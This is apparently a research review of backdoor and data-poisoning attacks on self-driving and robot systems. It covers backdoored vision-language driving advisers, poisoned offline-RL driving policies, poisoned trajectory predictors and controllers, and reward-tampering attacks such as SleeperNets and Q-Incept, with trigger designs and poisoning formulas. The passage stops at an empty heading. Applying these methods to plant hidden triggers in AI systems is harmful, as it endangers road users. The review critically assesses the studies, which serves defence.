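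The 5% poisoning rate is uncertain. Each pass through the data sampled 1,707 poisoned windows, which is 6.1% of the 28,130 training records. The rate is 5% only if the total includes the validation records. The sampled windows came from a pool of 2,613, built from 1,500 edited frames, so an attacker would have had to supply more poisoned data than the rate per pass implies. The test set was also small. The appendix lists 28 triggered validation windows for this setting, but nearly all the percentages in the main test are multiples of 1.25, which suggests about 80 windows.

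#### Other riders and other sensors

The backdoor also activated for objects similar to its trigger. When the researchers replaced the yellow rider with one in blue, the 5% model still lost the rider and kept driving in 24.6% of windows. With a yellow bicycle, the rate was 31.4%. They give no clean-model figures for these two objects, but both rates are well above the clean system's 12.5% for the yellow rider. A developer who tested the car with ordinary cyclists and delivery riders might well notice that it ignored them about a quarter of the time. Riders in yellow are also common in some cities, so ordinary traffic could trigger the backdoor and expose it.

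The poisoned clips would be hard to hide in a full driving log. The researchers edited only the front camera's images, so a log from a car with a laser scanner would contain no reflections from the inserted rider. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame would also detect that the rider vanished between two frames in the middle of the road. However, a developer would have to run these checks, and a video-only dataset has no laser scans to compare with the images.

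#### Waypoints without a moving car

In these tests, VaVAM output a list of waypoints, or future positions, but no car followed them. The caption of one illustration describes a collision, but the researchers state that they did not measure closed-loop collisions. A driving system replans many times a second, and the rider would appear larger in the image each time. The system might detect the rider a moment later and brake, or it might keep predicting an empty road until impact. The tests also don't account for the possibility that the rider could move aside, or for any separate emergency braking system that uses radar.

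The label "unsafe" is hard to interpret without knowing how the car is moving. In one analysis, the researchers counted a path as unsafe if its final point lay at least 1.0 ahead of the car. If the unit is metres, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second would also count as unsafe, because it needs about 8 metres to stop. The large difference between the clean and poisoned systems shows that the backdoor changed the paths, but not how many of those paths would have ended in a crash.

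### Models that answer in words

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to answer questions such as "what is the safe action?" from camera images, and a conventional planner turns the answer into control signals. Evaluations of two attacks on such models measured only the text of the answers.

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack on two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The attacker is a company that supplies the finished model. An image-editing model added an everyday object, such as a balloon or a football, to 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes. A language model then rewrote the correct answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The training set combined these 3,000 altered examples with 3,000 clean counterparts, so half of it was poisoned,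 a higher rate than any outside contributor of driving data could expect to reach.

In edited test images, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration between 57.8% of the time, with a fire hydrant, and 89.5%, with a balloon. Without the balloon, it did so in 1.1% of images. Ni and colleagues then tested the model on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, some of which they took themselves, and it recommended acceleration in 92% of them. This is evidence that a backdoor trained on edited images can respond to real objects. The model failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

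The attack needed the clean counterparts to stay hidden. When Ni and colleagues trained on altered examples alone, the model gave the dangerous answer for 96–100% of ordinary images, which a developer would have noticed at once. An attacker who poisons a small part of a large dataset doesn't have this problem, because the rest of the data teaches the model when to behave normally.

Further training on 3,000 additional clean images from the rear camera sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, in some cases to about zero. Ni and colleagues argue that companies relying on an outside model couldn't afford this training. That seems doubtful for driving, since a company adapting a general-purpose model to its own cars would probably use far more than 3,000 images.

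#### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* attacks a smaller model, with 235 or 769 million parameters, trained to answer questions about driving. The researchers call it DriveVLM, but it is not the better-known planning system of that name. The model's training data, DriveLM-nuScenes, pairs views from six cameras with questions and answers about the road.

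The trigger has two parts. An image generator paints graffiti on walls in the scene, and the question arrives in another language, for example Chinese instead of English. The attack succeeds if the model's answer contains text chosen by the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it did so in every triggered test. The researchers also tried each half of the trigger separately:

| Trigger | Smaller model at 2.5%, 5% and 10% | Larger model at 2.5%, 5% and 10% |
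|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Change of language only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Both | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |

Most of the attack's success comes from the change of language. In the larger model, the change of language succeeded slightly more often alone than with the graffiti, averaging 95% against 90%. However, a person at the roadside controls only the graffiti, since the question normally comes from the car's own software, always in the same language. A passenger who could ask questions might trigger the backdoor, but an innocent passenger who spoke that language might also trigger it by accident.

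Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases. If so, 75% means 15 out of 20, and the true rate could be between roughly 50% and 90%. Differences between neighbouring figures are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, although the gap between graffiti and language is too large to be due to chance.

For comparison, the researchers added a small fixed patch to the images, as Gu and colleagues did in their attack on sign detectors. The patch attack succeeded in 20–30% of tests at a poisoning rate of 2.5% and in 40–45% at 10%. In Car Racing, a patch on 2.31% of the frames gave nearly complete control without any false labels. The researchers attribute the patch's weaker effect in their own tests to the model's image encoder, which had been pretrained on a huge image collection and tends to suppress small, meaningless details. The racing policy's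 image network was trained from scratch on data in which the patch was one of the most informative features. If this explanation is right, results from small networks will overstate how easily a patch can poison a driving model built on a pretrained encoder.

### What "1%" meant for robot arms

Unlike these advisers, vision-language-action models output movements directly. The most detailed backdoor experiments on them used robot arms that picked up objects on a table, so they are only indirect evidence about cars. But they included closed-loop tests, in which the robots acted on their own outputs, and the attacks on driving video and text did not.

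Huang and colleagues tried to make robot arms switch to the attacker's task. In one group of tasks, they replaced five of 500 demonstrations (1%) with poisoned ones. With their method, the arms completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of 500 triggered runs. Two earlier attacks that used the same five demonstrations and the same basic trigger object had success rates of 14.8% and 7.6%.

The new method adjusts the trigger object's texture, size and position, and it also keeps clean and poisoned updates separate. The separation helps because the two updates often conflict. In ordinary mixed training, they conflicted 68% of the time. With separate updates and the related corrections, this fell to 38%.

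Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. The attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with the special training but an unadjusted trigger, and 68.8% of the time with the adjusted trigger but one shared set of weights for all the data. Most of the gain therefore came from the trigger. An attacker who has a copy of the model can prepare a trigger without controlling the developer's training, and many developers start from models that anyone can download.

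The 68.8% figure may still overstate how well a data-only attack works. Huang and colleagues' method also uses extra loss terms that direct the model's attention to the trigger, and no ordinary developer would include these. If they remained in the shared-weights test, poisoned data alone would be less effective. Their training also started from a model already fine-tuned on clean demonstrations of these tasks, while the earlier attacks started from the general base model.

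A low rate of completing the attacker's task can also understate the harm an attack does. The earlier attacks rarely got the arm to finish the new task, but they stopped it from finishing the original one in 93.6% and 87.4% of triggered runs, compared with 5.6% for an unpoisoned model. In nearly all the attacked runs, the arm moved towards the trigger object but failed at a later step, such as releasing or placing it. The failure rate is the closer comparison for driving, where one wrong movement can cause harm, and five demonstrations in ordinary training raised that rate sharply.

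The two earlier attacks also damaged normal behaviour. Without the trigger, the success rate fell from a published 97.6% to 86.2% under one attack and 91.6% under the other, enough for a careful developer to investigate. Results were less clear-cut on a real robot arm than in simulation. With two poisoned demonstrations added to 200 clean ones for each task, Huang and colleagues' method completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of 80 trials and prevented the original task in 90%. But the arm was already unreliable, failing 40% of its tasks even without the trigger.

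Guo and colleagues used a poisoning rate ten times as high, 10%, on a real robot arm. With 100 recordings for each of five tasks, that would be about ten poisoned recordings per task. They reversed every movement in the poisoned recordings. Across the five tasks and five models, the arm failed in 89.5–98.3% of the trials that began from the triggering position. Random movements were less effective than reversed ones, with failure rates of 68–76% in one model, apparently because they gave the model no consistent behaviour to learn.

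The tables give no failure rate for an arm with an unpoisoned policy started from the same unusual position. Some of those failures might have happened without the poisoning, since imitation policies often struggle in situations missing from their training data. The same attack was less reliable in simulation, where two of the five models failed in fewer than half of the triggered runs on a set of long tasks.

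### Driving policies still untested

A brief search found no 2026 study that planted a backdoor in a current driving policy and then let it drive in a closed loop, though one may exist. The search covered policies for CARLA (an open-source driving simulator) and NAVSIM (a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes), as well as models like Nvidia's Alpamayo. Trials on real vehicles have involved other kinds of driving system.

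The policies that researchers now build differ from the ones they have attacked. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of a closed-loop benchmark, describes several. TransFuser combines camera images with laser scans, so a trigger painted only into the images would reach only one of its two inputs. Hydra-MDP scores a fixed list of possible paths and picks one. It most resembles the racing policy with five actions, but it chooses whole paths, so the trigger would have to become linked to one path or a group of similar ones.

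Alpamayo writes a short explanation and then produces a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the model's vision-language part reads the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt before writing. A separate action expert then generates the path by flow matching, the method VaVAM uses, while reading the vision-language part's internal state at every layer. A backdoor that corrupts the explanation might leave the path unchanged, because that state covers the images as well as the written words. The attack on VaViM is a closer precedent, since it corrupted the internal representation the planner depended on.

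Closed-loop driving could make any of these attacks weaker or stronger. In Car Racing, 100 false commands had little effect on the policy when they came at random moments, but it lost control when they came in the bends. A car with several cameras, a laser scanner and frequent replanning has more chances to correct a bad output than the racing policy, but the consequences are far worse if it fails to. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who attacked policies in simulated traffic, some trained by behavioural cloning and others by offline reinforcement learning.

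## Experiments on policies learned from logged driving with rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an attacker can falsify rewards as well as actions. Chen and colleagues built on an earlier attack of this kind and took their 10% poisoning rate from it. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, describe that earlier attack as the first work on backdoors in offline reinforcement learning.

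An attacker might try adding a trigger to some records and lowering their rewards. Gong and colleagues point out that this would only discourage the good action. It wouldn't teach the policy which bad action to take instead, and a log of competent driving contains few bad actions to encourage. They therefore trained a second policy on the same log with the goal reversed, so that it learned to collect as little reward as possible. In a lane-keeping task, such a policy should leave the lane quickly. They then replaced randomly chosen records as follows:

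$$(s,\ a,\ r)\ \longrightarrow\ (s+\delta,\ a_w,\ r_h)$$

Here $s+\delta$ is the original observation with the trigger added, $a_w$ is the bad policy's action in that situation, and $r_h$ is a high reward.

Many offline algorithms stay close to the actions in the log because they can't try out others. Where the trigger is present, the log contains only bad actions, so staying close to it makes the policy more likely to choose them. The false rewards have the same effect. Behavioural cloning doesn't use the rewards, but it still learns the bad actions because it copies what is in the log.

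### Where the 10% rate comes from

Gong and colleagues tested three simulated robots and one driving task. In the driving task, a policy keeps a car in its lane in CARLA using a 48 by 48 pixel camera image. The log had 100,000 records, and the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image. They trained policies with nine algorithms and added the patch to each policy's input for 20 consecutive steps, about a tenth of an average drive. Driving scores fell by 47.4% on average.

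That average is a poor guide to the harm to a competent driver, because most of the nine policies could hardly drive even without the trigger. Five of the nine poisoned policies scored below 50 without it, while the best policy trained on clean data scored 440. Each percentage is the drop in score divided by the gap between the policy's score without the trigger and the worst driver's score of −143, so a weak policy can show a huge percentage drop after losing few points. One policy fell from −16 to −135, a drop of 94%. Behavioural cloning lost many more points, falling from 400 to 207, but its drop was only 35.5%. The three policies that drove well dropped by 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, or about 27% on average.

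When the patch appeared briefly at regular intervals, policies trained on clean data lost only 1.3% of their driving scores, so the backdoor caused most of the drop in poisoned policies. Spreading the triggered steps through the drive reduced the poisoned policies' scores by 20.1% on average, less than half the effect of roughly the same number of steps in one unbroken stretch.

The researchers tried poisoning 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of records and chose 10% because higher rates did more damage to normal performance. They didn't test lower rates, so 10% may not be the minimum the attack needs. An attacker who doesn't need to stay hidden may need much less. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that poisoning 1% of a dataset can cut a policy's performance by 90%. However, their attack has no trigger,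 so a developer would probably notice the poor performance in the first test.

### A trigger made of other cars

Chen and colleagues used other cars as the trigger because an attacker can't normally alter the victim's camera images. In the simplest of their three main patterns, two attacker cars come from behind and pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In another, one car passes while a second overtakes. In the most complicated, one car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while the other overtakes. The attacker wants the backdoored policy to respond by swerving left or, in some tests, braking hard.

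Working out every car's position at every moment by hand would take too long, so the researchers let rule-based driving programs control the attacker cars and checked whether the result matched the pattern they wanted. They did this with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and when. The formula requires each attacker car to enter a certain region of the road within a time window.

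A true-or-false answer would not distinguish a car that barely missed its region from one that was nowhere near it. The software therefore gives each scene a score, which is positive if the scene satisfies the formula. Under the usual scoring rule for such formulas, $d_i(t)$ is how far car $i$ is inside its region at time $t$, with a negative value if it is outside, and the whole scene scores

$$\min_{i}\ \max_{t\in[t_s,\,t_e]} d_i(t)$$

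The score takes the maximum over time because each car needs to enter its region only once, and the minimum over the two cars because both must succeed. If the left car gets 0.3 units inside its region but the right car never comes closer than 6 units to its own, the scene scores −6 and fails. A program then randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds until it finds scenes with positive scores.

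The victim's policy never receives the formula. It trains on the sensor readings from the successful scenes, with the victim's actions and rewards falsified.

### Teaching the policy what to ignore

A policy trained only on ordinary driving and complete triggers may learn a broader rule than the attacker intended. One passing car looks much like two passing cars in the policy's input, so a policy that swerves whenever a car passes could fit the poisoned records almost as well as the intended policy. It would also swerve in everyday traffic, and its developer would quickly notice.

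Chen and colleagues prevented this with their near-miss trajectories, which keep the victim's correct action. The policy can then fit all the data only by learning what distinguishes the trigger from the near misses. Policies trained without these trajectories failed in 78–100% of runs in which the attacker cars drove a near miss. Adding the trajectories reduced failures to zero on the easy task and 9–13% on the harder ones, no higher than in ordinary driving.

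These figures don't show how the policy would respond to the closest imitations of the trigger, because the researchers used only scenes scoring below −15 as near misses and left out those between −15 and zero. They also tested the policies on the same attacker set-ups that had produced the near misses. The procedure in their appendix accepts a scene only if every attacker car misses by that margin. Taken literally, this would exclude the case that motivated the method, in which one car passes correctly and the other doesn't.

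Moving the cut-off to −10 included near misses that were closer to the trigger but also weakened the attack. On the easy task, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 91% when the trigger was two cars passing together, and from 90% to 79% when it was the braking pattern. An attacker therefore has to give up some reliability to make the trigger more precise.

### How often the cars failed

The closed-loop tests ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on easy, medium and hard maps. The hard map includes crossroads and roundabouts. The policies controlled steering and throttle. Their reward came mainly from moving forward, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

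The policies that Chen and colleagues describe as end-to-end received 259 numbers from the simulator rather than raw images or laser scans. These included the car's speed and heading, the direction of the next checkpoint and the distances to nearby objects. A real end-to-end driving model would first have to find the other cars in its camera images, and errors in doing so could hide the trigger or set it off by accident. When the researchers deleted 5% of the distance readings to imitate fog, the attack still succeeded in 89% of runs with their strongest algorithm.

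The policies may also have been reacting to where the cars were at one moment rather than to the whole manoeuvre. The description of the input doesn't mention earlier moments or the speeds of other cars. This would explain why the researchers couldn't restrict the trigger to cars passing at a particular speed, even after adding near misses at other speeds.

The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. The trigger was two cars passing together, the target action was a sudden left turn, and the poisoning rate was 10%. BCQ and COptiDICE are offline reinforcement learning algorithms.

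| Task | Algorithm | Clean policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, no trigger | Poisoned policy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Behavioural cloning | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| Easy | BCQ | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Easy | COptiDICE | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | Behavioural cloning | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| Medium | BCQ | 22% | 28% | 83% |
| Medium | COptiDICE | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | Behavioural cloning | 25% | 35% | 31% |
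| Hard | BCQ | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| Hard | COptiDICE | 18% | 33% | 100% |

The headline result of 100% comes from COptiDICE, which the researchers used for their main tests because it had performed best on these tasks in earlier work. With behavioural cloning on the hard map, the policy failed four percentage points less often with the trigger than without it. That gap is well within chance for 100 runs, so there is no sign that the trigger caused extra failures.

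The trigger did change how that policy drove. Its average distance from a clean policy's path rose from 1.73 to 20.14, compared with about 60 for the other two algorithms. The backdoor was therefore present, but it either activated less often or left the car able to recover.

Imitation learning is also vulnerable to this attack. Chen and colleagues also trained a behavioural cloning policy on only the logged trajectories with a low safety cost. On the hard map, its failure rate rose from 36% without the trigger to 71% with it. The poisoned trajectories were short and had low costs, so they passed the filter. If the filter removed many ordinary drives, the poison would have made up a larger share of the remaining data. In CARLA, Gong and colleagues found behavioural cloning about as vulnerable as CQL, one of the better reinforcement learning policies in their test.

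A fifth algorithm, which combines a sequence model with safety constraints, failed in 65–73% of triggered runs and 15–34% of normal ones. The researchers suspect that randomness in its actions sometimes made it deviate from the attacker's target action.

#### What counts as a failure

A car fails its mission if it doesn't reach the destination safely, so the failure rates don't distinguish cars that crash from cars that leave the road or stop. This distinction matters most when the target action is sudden braking. Braking at the sight of two passing cars caused mission failure in every run, but stopping on an empty road is far less dangerous than swerving into another vehicle.

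The tables also include no results for a clean policy facing the attacker's cars. Some of the failures might have happened without a backdoor, especially in the pattern where the car ahead brakes suddenly. For the other two patterns, the low failure rates in the near-miss tests suggest that nearby attacker cars caused few failures on their own.

Complicated triggers worked less well. With COptiDICE and a left turn as the target action, the braking pattern caused failure in 90%, 73% and 56% of runs on the easy, medium and hard maps. A single passing car, which needs no coordination, caused failure in every run when the target action was braking, but ordinary traffic would set off that trigger constantly.

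The reported results also contain some inconsistencies. For example, the clean policy's rewards on the medium and hard maps swap places between two tables. The broad pattern appears in many separate tests, but small differences between maps deserve little weight.

### Would the attack stay hidden?

Some of the poisoned policies drove noticeably worse even without a trigger. On the hard map, the clean BCQ policy completed every run, but the poisoned one failed 37% of the time. Poisoning cut the behavioural cloning policy's average reward on the easy map from 211 to 95. A developer who had only the poisoned dataset would have no clean policy to compare against, and might blame the algorithm or the difficulty of the task.

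Ordinary traffic could also activate the trigger. To estimate how often, Chen and colleagues searched recordings of American roads from 2005 and 2006 and found that two cars passed together in the required way in 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770. They consider this rare enough for the attack to stay hidden. But if other vehicles passed a car 50 times a day, it would meet the pattern about once every two weeks. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet it about 65 times a day, so the company would soon have many recordings of unexplained swerves.

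### The attacker's share of the data

The 10% poisoning rate probably understates how much data the attacker had to supply, because the attacker also has to insert an equal number of near misses. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the 10% includes them, so there are several possibilities for a clean log of 1,000 trajectories:

| Reading of "10%" | Poisoned | Near misses | Total | Attacker's share |
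|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned trajectories in the final dataset, with near misses extra | 125 | 125 | 1,250 | 20% |
| Poisoned trajectories relative to the original log | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 16.7% |
| Both kinds in the final dataset | 56 | 56 | 1,112 | 10% |

If the 10% covers only the poisoned trajectories, the attacker's real share is 17–20%. The share of simulator steps would be smaller because the poisoned trajectories are typically much shorter than normal ones.

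The researchers tested poisoning rates from 10% to 40% on the hard map. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but lowered the policy's reward in ordinary driving. As in the earlier CARLA study, they tested nothing below 10%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether 1% would have worked. An outside data supplier might provide a fifth of a small research dataset, but is unlikely to provide that much of a large company's driving log.

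### Poisoning a forecast of other cars

In a modular self-driving car, a predictor forecasts where nearby vehicles will go, and a planner uses these forecasts to choose a path. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) attacks the predictor. The trigger is a slight change in another car's recent movement, which is meant to make the predictor forecast a false future, such as a turn towards the self-driving car.

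The attack bends the lanes in some training scenes. The researchers chose the bends so that training on them would push the predictor's weights towards the false forecast, much as Jha and colleagues chose false labels for images. The researchers also required the roads and movements to remain physically plausible. The trigger is not directly visible in the training data. The attacker needs a substitute model to design the changes, but this model can differ from the victim's.

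Poisoning 5% of the training sequences was enough for the attack to work, although this was again the lowest rate tested. In Argoverse, a public dataset with about 206,000 training sequences, that would mean altering roughly 10,000. The trigger raised one leading predictor's average error from 0.75 metres on ordinary scenes to 3.67 metres. An attack counted as successful if it made the forecast more than 1 metre worse than a clean model's forecast for the same scene. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 74–91% of cases across six predictors. It still succeeded in 86% of cases against that leading predictor when the attacker could see only half of the training data.

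An attack counts as a success here if it causes a large prediction error, even if the predicted path isn't the one the attacker wanted. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues didn't connect the predictors to a planner, so their results don't include any driving. A false forecast that a car will turn might make a planner brake, or it might have no effect because the car is too far away to matter. An end-to-end model that forecasts other cars' movements internally could have a similar weakness, but the study didn't include one.

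### Cruise control and lane keeping

When a policy outputs a planned path, a separate controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attacker could therefore poison the controller and leave the policy alone. Burbano and colleagues did this with two classical controllers, which are short formulas with a few adjustable numbers and contain no neural network. One of them, the PID controller, computes its command from an error $e_k$, such as the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead:

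$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i\sum_{j\le k} e_j T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. $T_s$ is the time between measurements, and the driving logs determine the three $K$ values. The other type, LQR, combines several measurements and minimises a running cost, which works much like a negative reward. It too has only a few numbers to tune, so an attacker can't hide a separate rule for a trigger in it.

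The attacker can, however, change how the controller responds to rhythm. A child on a swing goes higher when someone pushes in time with the swing's natural motion, while badly timed pushes of the same strength do much less. In a similar way, a cruise-control system may absorb one rhythm of speeding up and slowing down but amplify another. Its frequency response $G(\omega)$ describes this behaviour. For one input and one output, $|G(\omega)|$ is the size of the resulting swing divided by the size of the incoming one at frequency $\omega$. Burbano and colleagues altered the logs to raise the highest peak,

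$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_\omega |G(\omega)|$$

while keeping the controller stable. The car then drives normally unless something around it oscillates at about the right frequency.

The changes to the data can be tiny. In one lane-keeping test, the attacker altered 10% of the logged values, each by no more than a thousandth of the largest value in the dataset. This raised the system's amplification at the worst frequency from 1 to about 2.5. Altering every value raised it to about 5. The attacker computes the best change to each value using the engineer's tuning method and a model of the car.

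#### What the 100% crash rate means

In the cruise-control test in CARLA, the attacker drove in front, followed by a car with unpoisoned cruise control and then the victim. When the attacker sped up and slowed down, the middle car did the same, passing the pattern on to the victim.

In one simulated crash, the cars began at 72 km/h with a gap of 15 metres between them. The attacker braked, sped up after 5.5 seconds and braked again at 11 seconds. The victim reacted too late each time and was still accelerating when the attacker braked for the second time. The victim reached 100 km/h and hit the middle car at a relative speed of about 19 km/h, while the attacker drove on undamaged.

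The victim crashed in every test only when the attacker's peak acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 metres per second squared. With gentler driving, up to 3 metres per second squared, the crash rate was 33% for the PID controller and 78% for LQR. Clean controllers never crashed in either range.

Such a manoeuvre could be conspicuous. In the LQR example, one full cycle takes about 11 seconds. If the acceleration follows a smooth wave with that period and peaks at 5 metres per second squared, the attacker's speed swings by about 33 km/h in each direction. A driver nearby would certainly notice, and a human in the victim's car would have several seconds to take over. But the attacker doesn't need to be very precise, since random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration didn't reduce the number of crashes.

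The researchers also ran a version with two small wheeled robots travelling at 1 metre per second. A robot with a clean controller never hit the one in front, but the backdoored robot did in half of the tests when the leader varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and in every test with larger changes.

#### What the 62% measures

In the lane-keeping test, patches on the road made the car misjudge the centre of its lane in a regular rhythm. The reported 62% is not a crash rate or a share of runs. It measures how far the car crossed the lane line, as a percentage of the car's width:

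$$\text{encroachment} = \frac{|e_{\max}| - e_b}{W}\times 100\%$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, $e_b$ is the distance at which its side touches the line, and $W$ is its width of 2.09 metres. The PID-controlled car therefore went about 1.3 metres over the line. With LQR, the car went over by 43% of its width, or 0.9 metres.

The clean car scored 0% because Burbano and colleagues tested both cars with the weakest disturbance that would bring a clean car to the edge of its lane. A stronger disturbance would have pushed the clean car over the line too. With the PID controller, the backdoor made the car swing about 2.7 times as far from the lane centre, which could cause a head-on collision.

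## Experiments on policies trained in simulators

An attacker can alter a driving log before training starts. A policy that learns in a simulator generates its own data as it drives, so the attacker has to interfere during training, through either the training program or the simulator.

The poisoning rate here is the share of simulator steps in which the attacker adds the trigger to the observation. Kiourti and colleagues added it to 20,000 of 80 million steps, a rate of 0.025%. The same 20,000 steps would be 1% of a run of 2 million, so rates from runs of different lengths are hard to compare. The rate also excludes any tampering in steps without the trigger.

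### Rewarding the target action

Kiourti and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and stamped a small patch on some of the frames. In those frames they set the reward to +1 if the policy took the target action and −1 if it took any other. Their training method strengthens an action according to its advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average over all the actions the policy might take there. The −1 is necessary because rewarding every action in the marked frames would raise $V$ as much as $Q$, and no action would stand out.

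In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the policy's choices so that it takes the target action in half of the marked frames. Someone hired to run the training could do this. The weaker version changes only observations and rewards, which the supplier of a tampered game could do. In both versions, the poisoned policies took the target action in 99–100% of marked frames. In the game Breakout, they lost a life after about 25 such frames, compared with 723 for a clean policy shown the same patch.

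The attack came soon after the start of TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme's evaluation team then built backdoored agents for simpler tasks without images. It had mixed results with agents that begin acting against their users later and with groups of agents that train together.

### Retraining a finished traffic controller

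Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, simulated a 230-metre ring road on which ordinary drivers keep forming stop-and-go waves. One automated car had been trained with reinforcement learning to smooth out the waves.

The researchers poisoned the data used to retrain the controller after reinforcement learning. They recorded 80,000 observations and the finished controller's actions, added 800 trigger samples with false actions, and retrained the controller on the mixture. The poisoning rate of about 1% is therefore a share of retraining samples, and the method is closer to behavioural cloning with false labels than to poisoning reinforcement learning. The attacker needs the finished controller and a way to get the altered one into the car.

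The trigger was a combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. An attacker driving just ahead could produce it by slowing down. In one version, the automated car braked and then sped up, which restarted the traffic waves. In another, it accelerated into the attacker's car. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because the driver behind is usually blamed.

The insurance attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations, each with different starting conditions. In the same situation, a clean controller braked and avoided the collision. Without the trigger, the two controllers earned almost the same average reward, 468.2 and 469.2. The crashes were slow, however. In the one the researchers describe in detail, the automated car was travelling at about 14 km/h, and its speed and acceleration imply an impact at roughly 9 km/h.

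Wang and colleagues chose trigger values within the normal range of the traffic data, and two standard detection methods failed to separate the poisoned samples from the genuine ones. The disadvantage for the attacker is that an innocent driver is more likely to produce a trigger that resembles normal traffic.

### Editing finished drives

Rewards of +1 and −1 work poorly when the target action has serious consequences. Suppose a car in a motorway merging task can still earn 14 points by driving well, and the attacker wants it to merge right, which causes a crash and ends the drive. Merging right at the trigger earns 1 point and nothing afterwards. Driving well loses 1 point at the trigger but earns 14 later, for a total of 13, so the policy learns to ignore the trigger. The attacker could raise the rewards to +40 and −40, but rewards that large can distort how the policy drives at other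 times.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solved this by cancelling whatever follows the trigger. If $s'$ is the next state and $a^+$ is the target action, the attacker sets the reward at the trigger to

$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The second subtracts the expected value of the rest of the drive, so the total expected return equals the first term, even if the target action causes a crash. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier so that the false rewards don't affect ordinary driving.

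The attacker has to see how the rest of a drive went to estimate its value. In Kiourti and colleagues' attack, the attacker poisons steps during the interaction, and so has to decide whether to poison each one before the outcome is known. Rathbun and colleagues call this the inner loop. In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until a drive is over and edits the stored record before the policy trains on it, which Rathbun and colleagues call the outer loop. Both approaches assume that the attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training. Someone with that much access might find it easier to replace the finished policy.

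SleeperNets reached 100% attack success in six simulated tasks, averaged over three training runs each. The poisoning budget was 0.5% for the three car tasks and 0.03% or less for two Atari games and a stock-trading task. Rathbun and colleagues also varied the budget in the merging task, where success was 95% at 0.25% but only 1% at 0.1%, so the minimum effective budget was between those rates. At 5%, the attack still succeeded, but the policy's normal score fell by nearly a quarter.

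#### When the developer limits the rewards

Training programs often clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes the extreme values that SleeperNets depends on. A simple check for impossible rewards would also detect these values. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed Q-Incept, an attack that keeps every reward within its natural range.

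Q-Incept falsifies the recorded action. It finds steps in which the policy's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the merging example, the car avoided a crash and went on to earn its 14 points, but the record shows that it saw the trigger, merged right and did well. The policy never experiences the crash that merging right would have caused.

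The table gives the total reward that the policy would learn to expect at the trigger, leaving out discounting.

| Attack | Merge right | Drive well |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of +1 and −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 14 = 13 |
| SleeperNets | 1 + 0 = 1 | −14 + 14 = 0 |
| SleeperNets, rewards clipped to 0–1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 14 = 14 |
| Q-Incept, same limits | 1 + 14 = 15 | 0 + 14 = 14 |

Gong and colleagues' attack on logged data also pairs a trigger with a false action and a high reward. Q-Incept adds a genuinely good outcome after the false action, which matters for algorithms that optimize rewards over many steps.

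With rewards limited in this way, Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven tasks at poisoning rates of 0.1–0.3%. In the motorway merging task, however, it succeeded only 61.6% of the time even at a rate of 10%, with large differences between training runs. The two older attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time at that rate. In the earlier study, SleeperNets had reached 100% success in the same task at a rate of only 0.5%. A twentyfold increase in the poisoning rate therefore did not make up for the limit on rewards, which many developers impose anyway.

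Rathbun and colleagues suggest several reasons why the merging task resisted the attack. The task has no negative rewards, so the attacker can't punish the policy for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the drive at once, so the policy loses a lot of reward if it takes the target action. Developers could design other driving tasks with these properties, but the study didn't test whether that would protect against the attack.

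### A malicious simulator

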